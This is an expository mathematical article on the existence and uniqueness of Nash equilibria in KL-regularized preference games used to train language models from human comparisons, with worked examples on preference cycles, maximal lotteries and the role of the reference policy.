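# Existence and Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in KL-Regularized Preference Games

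## The preference game and the KL penalty

A preference game, which AI researchers use to train language models, is a two-player game in which each player chooses how to answer a question and a judge compares the answers. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on human judgments. Many of these are comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed aiming for a model that no rival model beats in these comparisons. Such a model plays a Nash equilibrium. Whether an equilibrium exists and is unique depends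 on the judge's preferences, the set of possible responses, and a penalty that most versions of the game include to keep the model near its starting point.

### The game without a penalty

Fix one prompt and a finite list of possible responses. The preference function P(y ≻ y') is the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y'. Munos and colleagues read it as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y. The definition makes only one demand:

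P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1.

A response therefore scores 1/2 against itself. Preferences need not be transitive, so y may usually beat y', and y' may usually beat y'', while y'' usually beats y. It often helps to work with the margin, P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, which is positive when y wins more often than it loses and zero when the two responses tie. Swapping the responses changes the margin's sign, so a table of margins is skew-symmetric.

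A language model does not hold one fixed response to a prompt. It samples, so the natural object to compare is a policy π, a probability distribution over responses. The preference function extends to policies by averaging. Draw y from π and, independently, y' from π', and take the expected result:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'), summed over all pairs of responses.

This expression is linear in each policy separately. For example, a policy that follows π₁ or π₂ with equal probability has a win rate halfway between theirs against any opponent.

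Now let one player choose π and receive P(π ≻ π') while the other chooses π' and receives P(π' ≻ π). The two payoffs always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum: whatever one side gains, the other loses. The game is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and the same formula pays them both. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies (π*, π'*) from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a constant-sum game that condition is the same as being a saddle point of the payoff:

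P(π ≻ π'*) ≤ P(π* ≻ π'*) ≤ P(π* ≻ π') for every π and π'.

The left inequality rules out a gain for the first player, and the right one does the same for the second, who wants the first player's payoff to be low.

Because the game is symmetric, both players get a payoff of 1/2 at any equilibrium. Either player could copy the opponent's policy and score exactly 1/2, so neither can be getting less than that, and the payoffs sum to 1. The right-hand inequality then implies that π* wins at least half the time against every rival policy, which is the property Munos and colleagues wanted.

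### Why a single best response can be missing

The game would hardly be needed if one response beat all the others. Social choice theorists call such an alternative a Condorcet winner. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) gives an example with 900 voters in three equal blocks, who rank three alternatives 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-3-1. Alternative 1 beats each of the others with probability 2/3, so the only equilibrium is to choose it every time.

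Munos and colleagues describe a population in which no response is preferred to both of the others. It has three types of people and three responses. Each type has a preference in only one comparison and picks either response with probability 1/2 in the other two. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. When the types are equally common, a third of the population prefers one response in each comparison and the rest split evenly, so the preferred response wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3. The table gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

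| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y₁** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **y₂** | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **y₃** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Any policy that always gives the same response loses to some other response with probability 2/3. If both players always choose y₁, they are not at an equilibrium, because either would do better by switching to y₂. The other player would then do better with y₃, and so on around the cycle. The policy that gives each response probability 1/3 scores (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2 against every response. No opponent can score above 1/2 against it, so the players are at an equilibrium when both use it.

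Suppose next that type 1 is a little rarer than the others, with share 1/3 − ε against 1/3 + ε/2 for each of the other two. The margin of y₂ over y₁ falls to 1/6 − ε/2, and the other two margins rise to 1/6 + ε/4. If an equilibrium policy uses all three responses, each of them must score exactly 1/2 against it. Solving those three equations gives every response a probability proportional to the margin between the *other two* responses. The equilibrium is then

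(1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε),

and it moves smoothly as ε passes through zero. A reward model behaves quite differently here. The usual kind, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability that y beats y' depend only on the difference between their scores, and no set of scores can put y₂ above y₁, y₁ above y₃ and y₃ above y₂. For small positive ε the fitted scores put y₁ slightly ahead, so an RLHF policy that maximizes reward gives y₁ every time, although y₂ still beats it almost two times in three. For small negative ε the same procedure gives y₂ every time.

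Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium fits a diverse population better because it gives nearly equal probability to three responses, each preferred by one type. This reading holds at ε = 0 but is less convincing away from it. When type 1 shrinks, y₃ loses probability even though type 1 has no opinion about it, while y₂, the response type 1 favours, becomes more likely. The equilibrium guarantees only that no rival beats it, so a group's share of the responses need not be proportional to its size.

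A cycle can arise even without indifference. In a second example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank all three responses without ties: y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂, y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁, and y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃. Each person's preferences are consistent, yet y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3. This is Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century.

How common such cycles are depends on what people are choosing between. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites strong evidence that most real political elections have a Condorcet winner. It also cites simulations with 15 voters in which the probability of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with fifty. A language model can give vastly more than fifty responses, so the trend suggests cycles, though simulated elections can't show how often they occur for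 real prompts. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites more direct evidence from two studies that observed cyclic or intransitive preferences in human preference data. It is safer for a theorem to allow cycles, and nearly all the results on these games do.

### Where the equilibrium concept came from

The equilibrium of the unpenalized game is much older than language models. According to Brandl and colleagues, Kreweras first considered it in 1965, as a way to choose when majority preferences form a cycle. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, proposed it independently and studied it in more detail. Fishburn wanted a lottery over the alternatives that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery", with the winner drawn from it. Such lotteries are now called maximal lotteries, and economists, mathematicians, political scientists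 and computer scientists have each rediscovered them since.

In the early versions, Kreweras considered only which side had the majority, whereas Fishburn also allowed the size of the majority to count. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, give a five-voter cycle in which a beats b by one vote, b beats c by three, and c beats a by one. Using only the majorities gives each alternative probability 1/3. Including their sizes gives a, b and c probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The preference games of machine learning use the sizes because their payoff is a probability of winning, so theorems about the majority-only version do not automatically apply to them.

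Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, brought the idea into machine learning. Their setting was a search engine that learns which ranking of documents to show by interleaving two rankings and observing what the user does. Earlier work had mostly assumed that one option beats all the others, but they argued that this assumption often fails. They instead sought a probability distribution over options such that an option drawn from it has at least an even chance against any other. They called this distribution, which is the same as a maximal lottery, the von Neumann winner, because von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that it exists.

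Munos and colleagues then made the equilibrium a training target for language models and added the penalty. According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), researchers linked this work back to voting theory in 2025 by showing that Nash learning from human feedback emulates maximal lotteries when a single model trains on a whole population's comparisons. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same lotteries to whole models rather than responses, as an alternative to leaderboards that force every system into one ranking.

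### The penalty

The penalty measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy μ, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)), summed over the responses.

The KL divergence KL(π‖μ) is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when π = μ and positive otherwise. It is infinite if any response has positive probability under π but zero probability under μ.

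Munos and colleagues give two reasons for adding the KL penalty. First, the preference function used in training is itself a learned model, and it is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, which the reference policy may well have generated. A policy that moves far from the reference could win comparisons that the preference model scores incorrectly. Second, developers may have a reference model they already know to be safe and want the trained model to stay close to it. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the penalty stabilizes learning and limits how far the model drifts from following instructions. The penalty also determines how many equilibria there are, but none of these reasons for adding it concerns uniqueness.

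The regularized game has the payoff

J(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π'‖μ),

where the penalty strength τ is a positive number. Each player pays for its own distance from the reference and collects what the opponent pays. Take the equal-shares cycle above with a reference policy of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and τ = 0.1. A policy that always gives y₂ beats the reference with probability 0.542. Its KL divergence is log 4, about 1.386, so its payoff is 0.542 − 0.139 = 0.403. It wins more comparisons than it loses and still comes out behind. The value of τ in practice can be much smaller. In their experiments on text summarization, Munos and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.02 and settled on 0.008, at which a KL divergence of 10 costs 0.08, as much as eight percentage points of win rate.

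Swapping the players shows why the opponent's penalty appears with a plus sign. Write out both payoffs and add them:

J(π, π') + J(π', π) = [P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π)] + τ[−KL(π‖μ) + KL(π'‖μ) − KL(π'‖μ) + KL(π‖μ)] = 1.

The first bracket equals 1 by the basic property of the preference function, and the terms in the second cancel. The penalized game is therefore still symmetric and constant-sum. Setting π' = π gives J(π, π) = 1/2, so the copying argument still works and every equilibrium has value 1/2. The cancellation requires both divergences to be finite, since infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the players must keep to responses that μ can produce.

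The plus term does not change a player's best responses. A player cannot change the opponent's KL divergence, so adding it to the player's payoff shifts the payoff of every policy by the same amount. Munos and colleagues drop the term in their uniqueness proof and give each player only P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖μ), which leaves the equilibria unchanged. Including the term makes the payoffs sum to a constant, so saddle-point theory applies.

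The payoff J is no longer a probability, however, and with a large τ it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. An equilibrium policy of the regularized game has a payoff of at least 1/2 against every rival, but that payoff includes both policies' KL penalties. A rival further from μ may therefore win more than half of its direct comparisons with the equilibrium policy.

Papers also differ in how they scale margins. Dudík and colleagues, like most social choice theorists, let margins run from −1 to 1, which makes them twice as large as the margins here. This difference matters only when there is a penalty, in which case τ must also be twice as large on their scale to describe the same game.

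### What there is to prove

The first question is whether an equilibrium exists, since the definition does not guarantee one. The cycle, for example, has no equilibrium if players cannot randomize. If they can, a minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium when there are finitely many responses. The proof needs more care when the response space is infinite.

An equilibrium is a pair of policies, which may differ. Training produces one model, so a trainer wants a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. If the game has exactly one equilibrium, it must be symmetric, because swapping the players' policies also gives an equilibrium, which can only be the same one.

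Uniqueness is harder to establish than existence, and it is easily confused with the weaker fact that all equilibria of these games have the value 1/2. Equilibria with the same value can be different policies. For example, if a prompt has only two responses and they tie, every policy is an equilibrium of the unpenalized game, including the one that always gives the first response and the one that always gives the second. So knowing that a trained policy gets a payoff of 1/2 against the best rival isn't enough to determine which responses users will see.

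"The Nash policy" is a definite training target only if exactly one Nash policy exists. If there are several, two training runs can both succeed but produce models that behave differently. A convergence theorem that bounds the distance from the current policy to π*, such as the main theorem of Munos and colleagues, also requires π* to be unique.

Munos and colleagues prove in an appendix that the regularized game has a unique equilibrium. Later work mostly cites the result in a sentence, under varying conditions. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) derives uniqueness from the curvature that the KL term adds, assumes a reference policy that gives every response positive probability, and calls the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics. Cai and colleagues restrict the players to policies with the same support as the reference policy μ, meaning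 policies that give positive probability to exactly the same responses as μ. Munos and colleagues include no support condition in their proposition.

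## Why an equilibrium exists when responses are finite in number

When there are finitely many responses, both the unregularized and the regularized game have an equilibrium. Minimax theorems prove this for both games. A fixed-point argument works only for the regularized game, but it also gives a formula for the equilibrium policy. The regularized game needs a restriction on which responses the players may use, and some published proofs leave it out.

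### The minimax theorems

Suppose the first player has to announce a policy π before the second player chooses. The second player will pick the reply that is worst for π, so the most the first player can guarantee is

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

If the second player has to announce first, the first player gets the min-max, which applies the same two operations in the opposite order. Announcing first is never an advantage, so the max-min is never larger than the min-max, but it can be smaller. For example, in the three-response cycle from Munos and colleagues, each response beats one of the others with probability 2/3. If players can't randomize, the opponent of whoever announces first can pick the response that beats the announced one, so the max-min is 1/3 and the min-max is 2/3.

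In 1928 von Neumann proved that randomizing closes this gap. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) restates the theorem: a bilinear function on two finite-dimensional simplices has a saddle point, so its max-min equals its min-max. A simplex here is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, which is the set of policies for one prompt. Bilinear means linear in each argument separately, as P(π ≻ π') is. The theorem therefore applies to the unregularized game, with no assumption about ties, cycles or the size of the margins.

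Equal max-min and min-max values produce an equilibrium. Let v be the common value, π* a policy that attains the max-min, and π'* a policy that attains the min-max. Then π* gets at least v against every policy, and no policy gets more than v against π'*. The payoff when they play each other is therefore exactly v, and neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a saddle point.

The KL penalty makes the payoff J curved, so the bilinear theorem no longer applies. Von Neumann's 1928 paper in fact covered some curved payoffs too, but most later authors quote only the bilinear case, and papers on preference games usually cite Sion for the rest. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, give Sion's theorem in the following form. Let X and Y be convex sets, with X compact, and let f(x, y) be a real-valued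 payoff that one player minimizes over x and the other maximizes over y. Suppose that

- for each fixed y, f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x;
- for each fixed x, f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in y.

Then min over x of sup over y of f(x, y) equals sup over y of min over x of f(x, y). The theorem has a supremum where von Neumann's has a maximum because Y need not be compact, so the maximizing player might approach the best value without reaching it.

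A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its limit points. Every concave function is quasi-concave and every convex function is quasi-convex, so the weaker "quasi" conditions hold here. At a limit point, an upper semicontinuous function may jump up but not down, and a lower semicontinuous function may do the reverse. A continuous function is both upper and lower semicontinuous.

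For now, assume that μ gives every response positive probability. The set of policies is then convex and compact, for the same reasons as before. The KL divergence splits into two sums over responses:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) log π(y) − Σ π(y) log μ(y).

The function t log t is convex and tends to 0 as t does, so the first sum is convex and continuous even where some probabilities are zero. The second sum is linear in π with finite coefficients. So J is continuous, and it is concave in π because it is a linear win rate minus a convex penalty. It is convex in π' because the penalty on π' is added instead of subtracted. All of Sion's premises therefore hold, and the regularized game has a saddle point.

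### Responses that the reference excludes

Now suppose that μ(y) = 0 for some response y. Any policy that gives y positive probability then has infinite KL divergence from μ. As a result, J is −∞ if only the first player uses y, +∞ if only the second does, and undefined if both do. Sion's theorem requires a real-valued function, so it no longer applies to J on the full simplex.

Munos and colleagues derive existence from the payoff's concavity and convexity, citing Sion and Rosen's 1965 theorem on concave games. Without a support condition, their argument is complete only if μ gives every response positive probability. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) leave the same gap in their existence proof in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They state that the regularized payoff is continuous, which is false when players may use responses that have zero probability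 under μ.

The fix is to let the players use only responses in the support of μ, which removes no equilibria. To see why, we can drop the opponent's penalty from each player's payoff, which leaves best replies unchanged and avoids subtracting infinities. A player who uses an excluded response then gets −∞, while one who plays μ gets at least 0, so no best reply uses an excluded response.

Ye and colleagues, like Cai and colleagues, do restrict the policies, but to those with "the same support" as the reference. Read literally, this is slightly too strict. With two responses, it requires both probabilities to be strictly positive. Policies that give the first response probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on then converge to one that gives it probability 0, which is outside the set. The set therefore isn't compact, and Sion's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Ye and colleagues instead take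 the existence result from Munos and colleagues, which brings back the missing condition.

It is enough to require that a policy's support lie within the support of μ. The policies that meet this requirement form a simplex, which is compact and convex, and J is continuous on it. Requiring the two supports to be equal gives a smaller set of policies with the same equilibria. Every equilibrium on the larger set gives positive probability to every response in the support of μ, so it also belongs to the smaller set. Conversely, if no policy in the smaller set beats an equilibrium, then by continuity no limit of such policies does either, and every policy in the larger set is such a limit.

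An equilibrium of the regularized game is guaranteed to be unbeaten only among policies that the reference μ allows, and only when both players' penalties are counted. A response that μ excludes is left out of the game, even if it would win nearly every comparison. A reference language model rarely excludes a response entirely. Its softmax layer gives every token positive probability, so it excludes no text within its length limit unless its developers truncate the sampling.

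### The value 1/2 and a symmetric equilibrium

A minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point, but the two players might use different policies there. Because the game is symmetric, there is also a saddle point in which both use the same policy. Lang and colleagues prove this result for whole conversations, and the same argument works for a single response.

First, a max-min policy exists. Let g(π) be the lowest payoff π can get against any opponent. In the finite game, g is continuous and the set of policies is compact, so g reaches its maximum at some policy π*. Lang and colleagues use only the weaker fact that a minimum of upper semicontinuous functions is upper semicontinuous, which is enough for a maximum to exist.

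Either player can copy the other and score 1/2, so the max-min is at most 1/2 and the min-max is at least 1/2. Symmetry alone gives only these bounds. In the cycle without randomizing, for example, the max-min is 1/3 and the min-max is 2/3. When the players can randomize, the two values are equal by the minimax theorem, so both must be 1/2.

So J(π*, π') ≥ 1/2 for every π'. Because the payoffs sum to 1, J(π', π*) = 1 − J(π*, π') ≤ 1/2 for every π'. These are the two saddle-point inequalities at (π*, π*), so a max-min policy played against itself is an equilibrium. The same argument works when τ = 0, so the unregularized game also has a symmetric equilibrium.

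Ye and colleagues instead derive the equilibrium's symmetry from its uniqueness by swapping the players' policies. This is valid for the regularized game but doesn't help in an unregularized game with several equilibria. The max-min argument doesn't depend on uniqueness.

### The best reply to a fixed opponent

The minimax proof establishes that π* exists but gives little idea of what it looks like. Kang (2026) gives a more informative proof in an appendix to *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, a paper mainly about how quickly a reward model learns to identify the best response. The appendix extends the analysis to general preferences, including preference probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and proves existence from scratch.

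Hold the opponent's policy π' fixed. Each response y then has a definite score P(y ≻ π'), the probability that it beats a response drawn from π'. The player wants to maximize the average score minus the penalty, P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖μ). Define a new policy T(π') by

T(π')(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ).

This is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, then rescaled so that the total is 1. To see that it is the best reply, take logarithms and rearrange:

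P(y ≻ π') = τ log(T(π')(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z.

Average both sides over y drawn from π and subtract τ KL(π‖μ). The terms in log μ(y) cancel, leaving

P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖μ) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖T(π')).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π = T(π') and negative for every other policy, so T(π') is the unique best reply.

For example, take the three-response cycle with μ = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and τ = 0.1, and suppose the opponent plays μ. The three responses score 0.5, 0.542 and 0.458, and the best reply is about (0.479, 0.363, 0.158). Its regularized payoff is 0.504, compared with the 0.403 found earlier for always giving y₂, the highest-scoring response. The best reply moves some probability towards y₂ but stays fairly close to the reference.

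### A policy that is the best reply to itself

If a policy π* is its own best reply, meaning T(π*) = π*, then neither player gains by changing policy when both use it. We can therefore find an equilibrium by finding such a π*.

An equilibrium exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, under which every continuous map from a nonempty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. With two responses, a policy is a single number between 0 and 1, and the theorem holds because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal.

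To apply Brouwer's theorem, Kang checks that T is continuous. The score P(y ≻ π') is linear in π', and the exponential is continuous. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so Z lies between 1 and exp(1/τ), and dividing by it preserves continuity. T is therefore a continuous map from the simplex to itself. Kang applies the theorem to the full simplex, which includes policies that give positive probability to responses with zero probability under μ. No infinities arise, because the formula for T contains no KL divergence and T(π') gives those responses zero probability.

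The theorem therefore supplies a policy that satisfies

π*(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z.

This is the fixed-point equation, and π* appears on both sides of it, since the scores depend on the opponent's policy and the opponent is also playing π*. To confirm that the solution is an equilibrium, put π' = π* into the best-reply identity and add the opponent's penalty to both sides. The payoff of π* against itself is 1/2, which fixes the constant, and the result is

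J(π, π*) = 1/2 − τ KL(π‖π*).

Every policy other than π* gets less than 1/2 against π*. The payoffs sum to 1, so π* gets at least 1/2 against every policy, and the saddle-point inequalities hold. Kang's uniqueness proof also starts from the identity.

In the cycle with μ = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and τ = 0.1, solving the equation numerically gives about (0.419, 0.352, 0.229). Brouwer's theorem provides no method for finding the solution, and the obvious method, repeatedly replacing a policy with its best reply, can fail. If the reference in the same cycle is uniform, the equilibrium is uniform too, and one round of best replies multiplies a small departure from it by √3/(18τ). When τ is below about 0.096, this factor is greater than 1 and the policies spiral away from the equilibrium.

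Unlike the minimax proof, the fixed-point proof also requires τ > 0. At τ = 0 a player may have many best replies, since any mixture of the top-scoring responses does equally well. Best replies then don't define a single-valued map, which Brouwer's theorem requires.

### How far the equilibrium can move from the reference

The best-reply formula applies to any equilibrium, even when the players' policies differ, because each policy must be the best reply to the other. The exponential factor is never zero, so every equilibrium policy gives positive probability to every response that μ does. Lang and colleagues draw the same conclusion for conversations. Since policies can't use responses that μ excludes, an equilibrium policy has exactly the same support as μ.

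Kang also bounds how much any probability can change. The exponential factor and Z both lie between 1 and exp(1/τ), so

exp(−1/τ) ≤ π*(y)/μ(y) ≤ exp(1/τ).

For a symmetric equilibrium, the lower bound can be improved to exp(−1/(2τ)). Rearranging the fixed-point equation and summing over y shows that 1/Z is the average of exp(−P(y ≻ π*)/τ) over responses drawn from π*. The average score of π* against itself is 1/2, and the exponential is convex, so 1/Z is at least exp(−1/(2τ)). Each response's probability under π* is at least 1/Z times its reference probability, and so at least exp(−1/(2τ)) times it.

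The upper bound is enormous at the settings people use in practice. With τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose for summarization, exp(1/τ) is about 2 × 10⁵⁴. Even this bound can keep a long response rare, because its probability under the reference is so small. If each token of a 200-token response has probability 1/2 under the reference, the whole response has probability about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and the bound limits it to about one in a million at equilibrium. Without regularization, an equilibrium could give the same response every time.

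Ye and colleagues cite reward-based RLHF runs in which the ratio of the trained model's probability to the initial model's averaged more than exp(25). The bounds imply that an equilibrium policy in a preference game could reach such a ratio only if τ were below 0.04.

### Two responses

With two responses, a and b, the fixed-point equation has an exact solution. Let m = P(a ≻ b) − 1/2 be the margin of a over b. Against an opponent who plays π', the scores are

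P(a ≻ π') = 1/2 + m π'(b) and P(b ≻ π') = 1/2 − m π'(a).

The difference between them is m(π'(a) + π'(b)), which is just m. The opponent's policy has dropped out, so the best reply is the same against everyone and must be the equilibrium policy. Dividing the formula for a by the formula for b gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = (μ(a)/μ(b)) exp(m/τ).

The equilibrium odds are the reference odds multiplied by exp(m/τ). Suppose the reference policy chooses a with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.8, a beats b with probability 0.75, and τ = 0.1. The reference odds are 1 to 4, and exp(2.5) is about 12.18, so the equilibrium odds are about 3.05 to 1. The equilibrium policy therefore chooses a with probability about 0.753.

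The unregularized equilibrium would always give response a. A rival policy that does the same beats the regularized equilibrium in 56% of direct comparisons, but its payoff is only 0.472 because it is further from μ and its KL penalty is therefore larger.

The support restriction can exclude a response that beats all the others, as happens when we add a third response c that beats both a and b with probability 0.9. Without a penalty, the only equilibrium is to give c every time. If μ(c) = 0, the regularized equilibrium is still 0.753 for a and 0.247 for b, although c would beat it nine times in ten. Allowing c makes little difference if its reference probability is very small. If μ(c) is one in a million, with that probability taken proportionally from a and b, the equilibrium gives c with probability of about 0.0001. A rival that always gives c still wins nine comparisons in ten, but the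 penalty lowers its payoff to about −0.41.

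## Ties and multiple equilibria without a penalty

Without a penalty, an equilibrium policy (also called a maximal lottery) always exists, but there may be infinitely many. This happens, for example, when a prompt has only two responses and they tie. In larger games, ties don't always produce multiple equilibria, and some games have many equilibria without any ties.

### The set of maximal lotteries

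A policy π is a maximal lottery if no response beats it more than half the time:

P(y ≻ π) ≤ 1/2 for every response y.

Checking single responses is enough, because a rival policy's win rate is an average of the win rates of its responses. Each response gives one linear inequality in the probabilities that π assigns, and there are finitely many responses, so the policies that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polytope, which may be a single point. Any mixture of two maximal lotteries is also a maximal lottery. Brandl (2016) points out in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a game therefore has either exactly one or infinitely many. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that the corners of the polytope have rational coordinates if the margins come from counting votes.

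Maximal lotteries are also interchangeable. Let π and ρ be two of them. No policy beats either one more than half the time, and their win rates against each other add up to 1, so both win rates are 1/2. Neither player can do better by switching policies, so π against ρ is an equilibrium, just as π against itself is.

Games in general lack this property. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) gives a coordination game in which two players get 2 each if both choose action 1, 1 each if both choose action 2, and nothing if their choices differ. Both ways of matching are equilibria, but players who aim for different equilibria get nothing. In a preference game, the players don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play, though a developer about to release one of the policies may still care a great deal which one it is.

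### Paraphrases and a square

Let a and a' be two wordings of the same answer. The judge has no preference between them and prefers either one to a third response b with probability 0.75. If a policy produces b with probability r, then a scores 1/2 + r/4 against it, so r must be zero at an equilibrium. When r is zero, a and a' each score 1/2 and b scores 1/4, however the policy divides its probability between the two wordings. The maximal lotteries are therefore (s, 1 − s, 0) for every s between 0 and 1.

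The equilibria here differ only in how they divide probability among wordings of the same response. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries satisfy composition-consistency, a general property that covers such cases. Suppose every voter ranks a group of alternatives next to each other, so that all its members fare equally well against anything outside the group. To find the maximal lotteries, we can merge the group into a single alternative, solve the smaller game, and then divide the merged alternative's probability according to a maximal lottery of the group on its own. For example, if one response in the three-response cycle comes in two tied wordings, the two wordings share a probability of 1/3 in any proportion, and the other two responses keep 1/3 each.

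In a less benign example, four annotators rank four responses in the orders abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, with the best response first. Three of the four prefer a to b, three prefer b to c, three prefer c to d, and three prefer d to a. They split evenly between a and c, and between b and d. If we place the responses in order around the corners of a square, each one beats the next and ties with the one diagonally opposite.

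Against a policy π, response a scores 1/2 + (π(b) − π(d))/4 and c scores 1/2 + (π(d) − π(b))/4. Neither score exceeds 1/2 only if π(b) = π(d). The scores of b and d likewise require π(a) = π(c). So the maximal lotteries are

(s, 1/2 − s, s, 1/2 − s) for every s between 0 and 1/2.

The policy gives only a or c at s = 1/2, and only b or d at s = 0. Two models trained to these policies would never give the same response to the prompt, but the annotators' preferences give no reason to choose one over the other, because each policy scores exactly 1/2 against each of the four responses. With a KL penalty, each example has a single equilibrium, and the reference policy determines which one.

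Changing one comparison in the square gives equilibria that differ in quality. *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (Brill, Freeman and Conitzer, 2021) studies games in which a designer can still choose some of the payoffs, and one of its examples is the square with the result of a against d left open. If a beats d instead of losing to it, the maximal lotteries are the mixtures of a and c in which a has probability at least 1/2. Like all maximal lotteries, these tie with one another and lose to no policy, but they don't all do equally well against a weaker opponent. At the square's margins, a policy that always gives a beats b 75% of the time, while an equal mixture of a and c only breaks even with b.

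### What the number of equilibria depends on

Suppose again that π and ρ are maximal lotteries. The responses with positive probability in ρ score 1/2 against π on average, and none scores more than 1/2, so each scores exactly 1/2 (complementary slackness). A response that scores less than 1/2 against at least one maximal lottery therefore has probability zero in all of them. Conversely, a response that scores exactly 1/2 against every maximal lottery has positive probability in at least one of them, a result Brandl takes from a 1994 survey by Raghavan.

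Let S be the set of responses that at least one maximal lottery uses. Social choice theorists call it the essential set. Since mixtures of maximal lotteries are maximal too, some maximal lottery uses every response in S, as Brill and colleagues point out. Let M_S be the table of margins among the responses in S. By complementary slackness, every maximal lottery satisfies M_S π = 0, so it lies in the kernel of M_S, the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. Counting dimensions gives

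dimension of the set of maximal lotteries = |S| − rank(M_S) − 1.

We subtract 1 because probabilities must add up to 1. The responses outside S don't reduce the dimension because, by Raghavan's theorem, some maximal lottery strictly beats each of them. In the paraphrase example, S has two responses and M_S has rank 0. In the square, S has four responses and M_S has rank 2. Both sets of maximal lotteries therefore have dimension 1, so they are line segments.

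A skew-symmetric matrix has even rank, so the dimension can be zero only if |S| is odd. A unique maximal lottery therefore always gives positive probability to an odd number of responses. Brandl traces this observation to Kaplansky (1945).

The formula contains the rank of the margin matrix but no term for ties. In the following game, every comparison has a clear winner. The table gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

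| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **b** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **c** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **d** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The policy (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4) scores 1/2 against every response, and so does (1/2, 0, 1/3, 1/6). Both are maximal lotteries, as is every mixture of the two. The margins happen to satisfy

M(a,b)M(c,d) − M(a,c)M(b,d) + M(a,d)M(b,c) = 0,

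which makes the four-by-four matrix singular. The left side is the Pfaffian of the matrix, and its square is the determinant.

Multiple equilibria always require a coincidence of this kind. Brandl's argument starts from the fact that if a game has several maximal lotteries, one of them, π, gives zero probability to some response i that scores exactly 1/2 against π. The margin matrix of the responses that π uses is singular, and it stays singular when we add i. One of these two groups has an even number of members, so a game with several maximal lotteries always has an even-sized group of responses with a singular margin matrix. For a group of two, the matrix is singular exactly when the two responses tie. Multiple equilibria therefore require a tie when there are three responses or fewer, but not when there are four or more.

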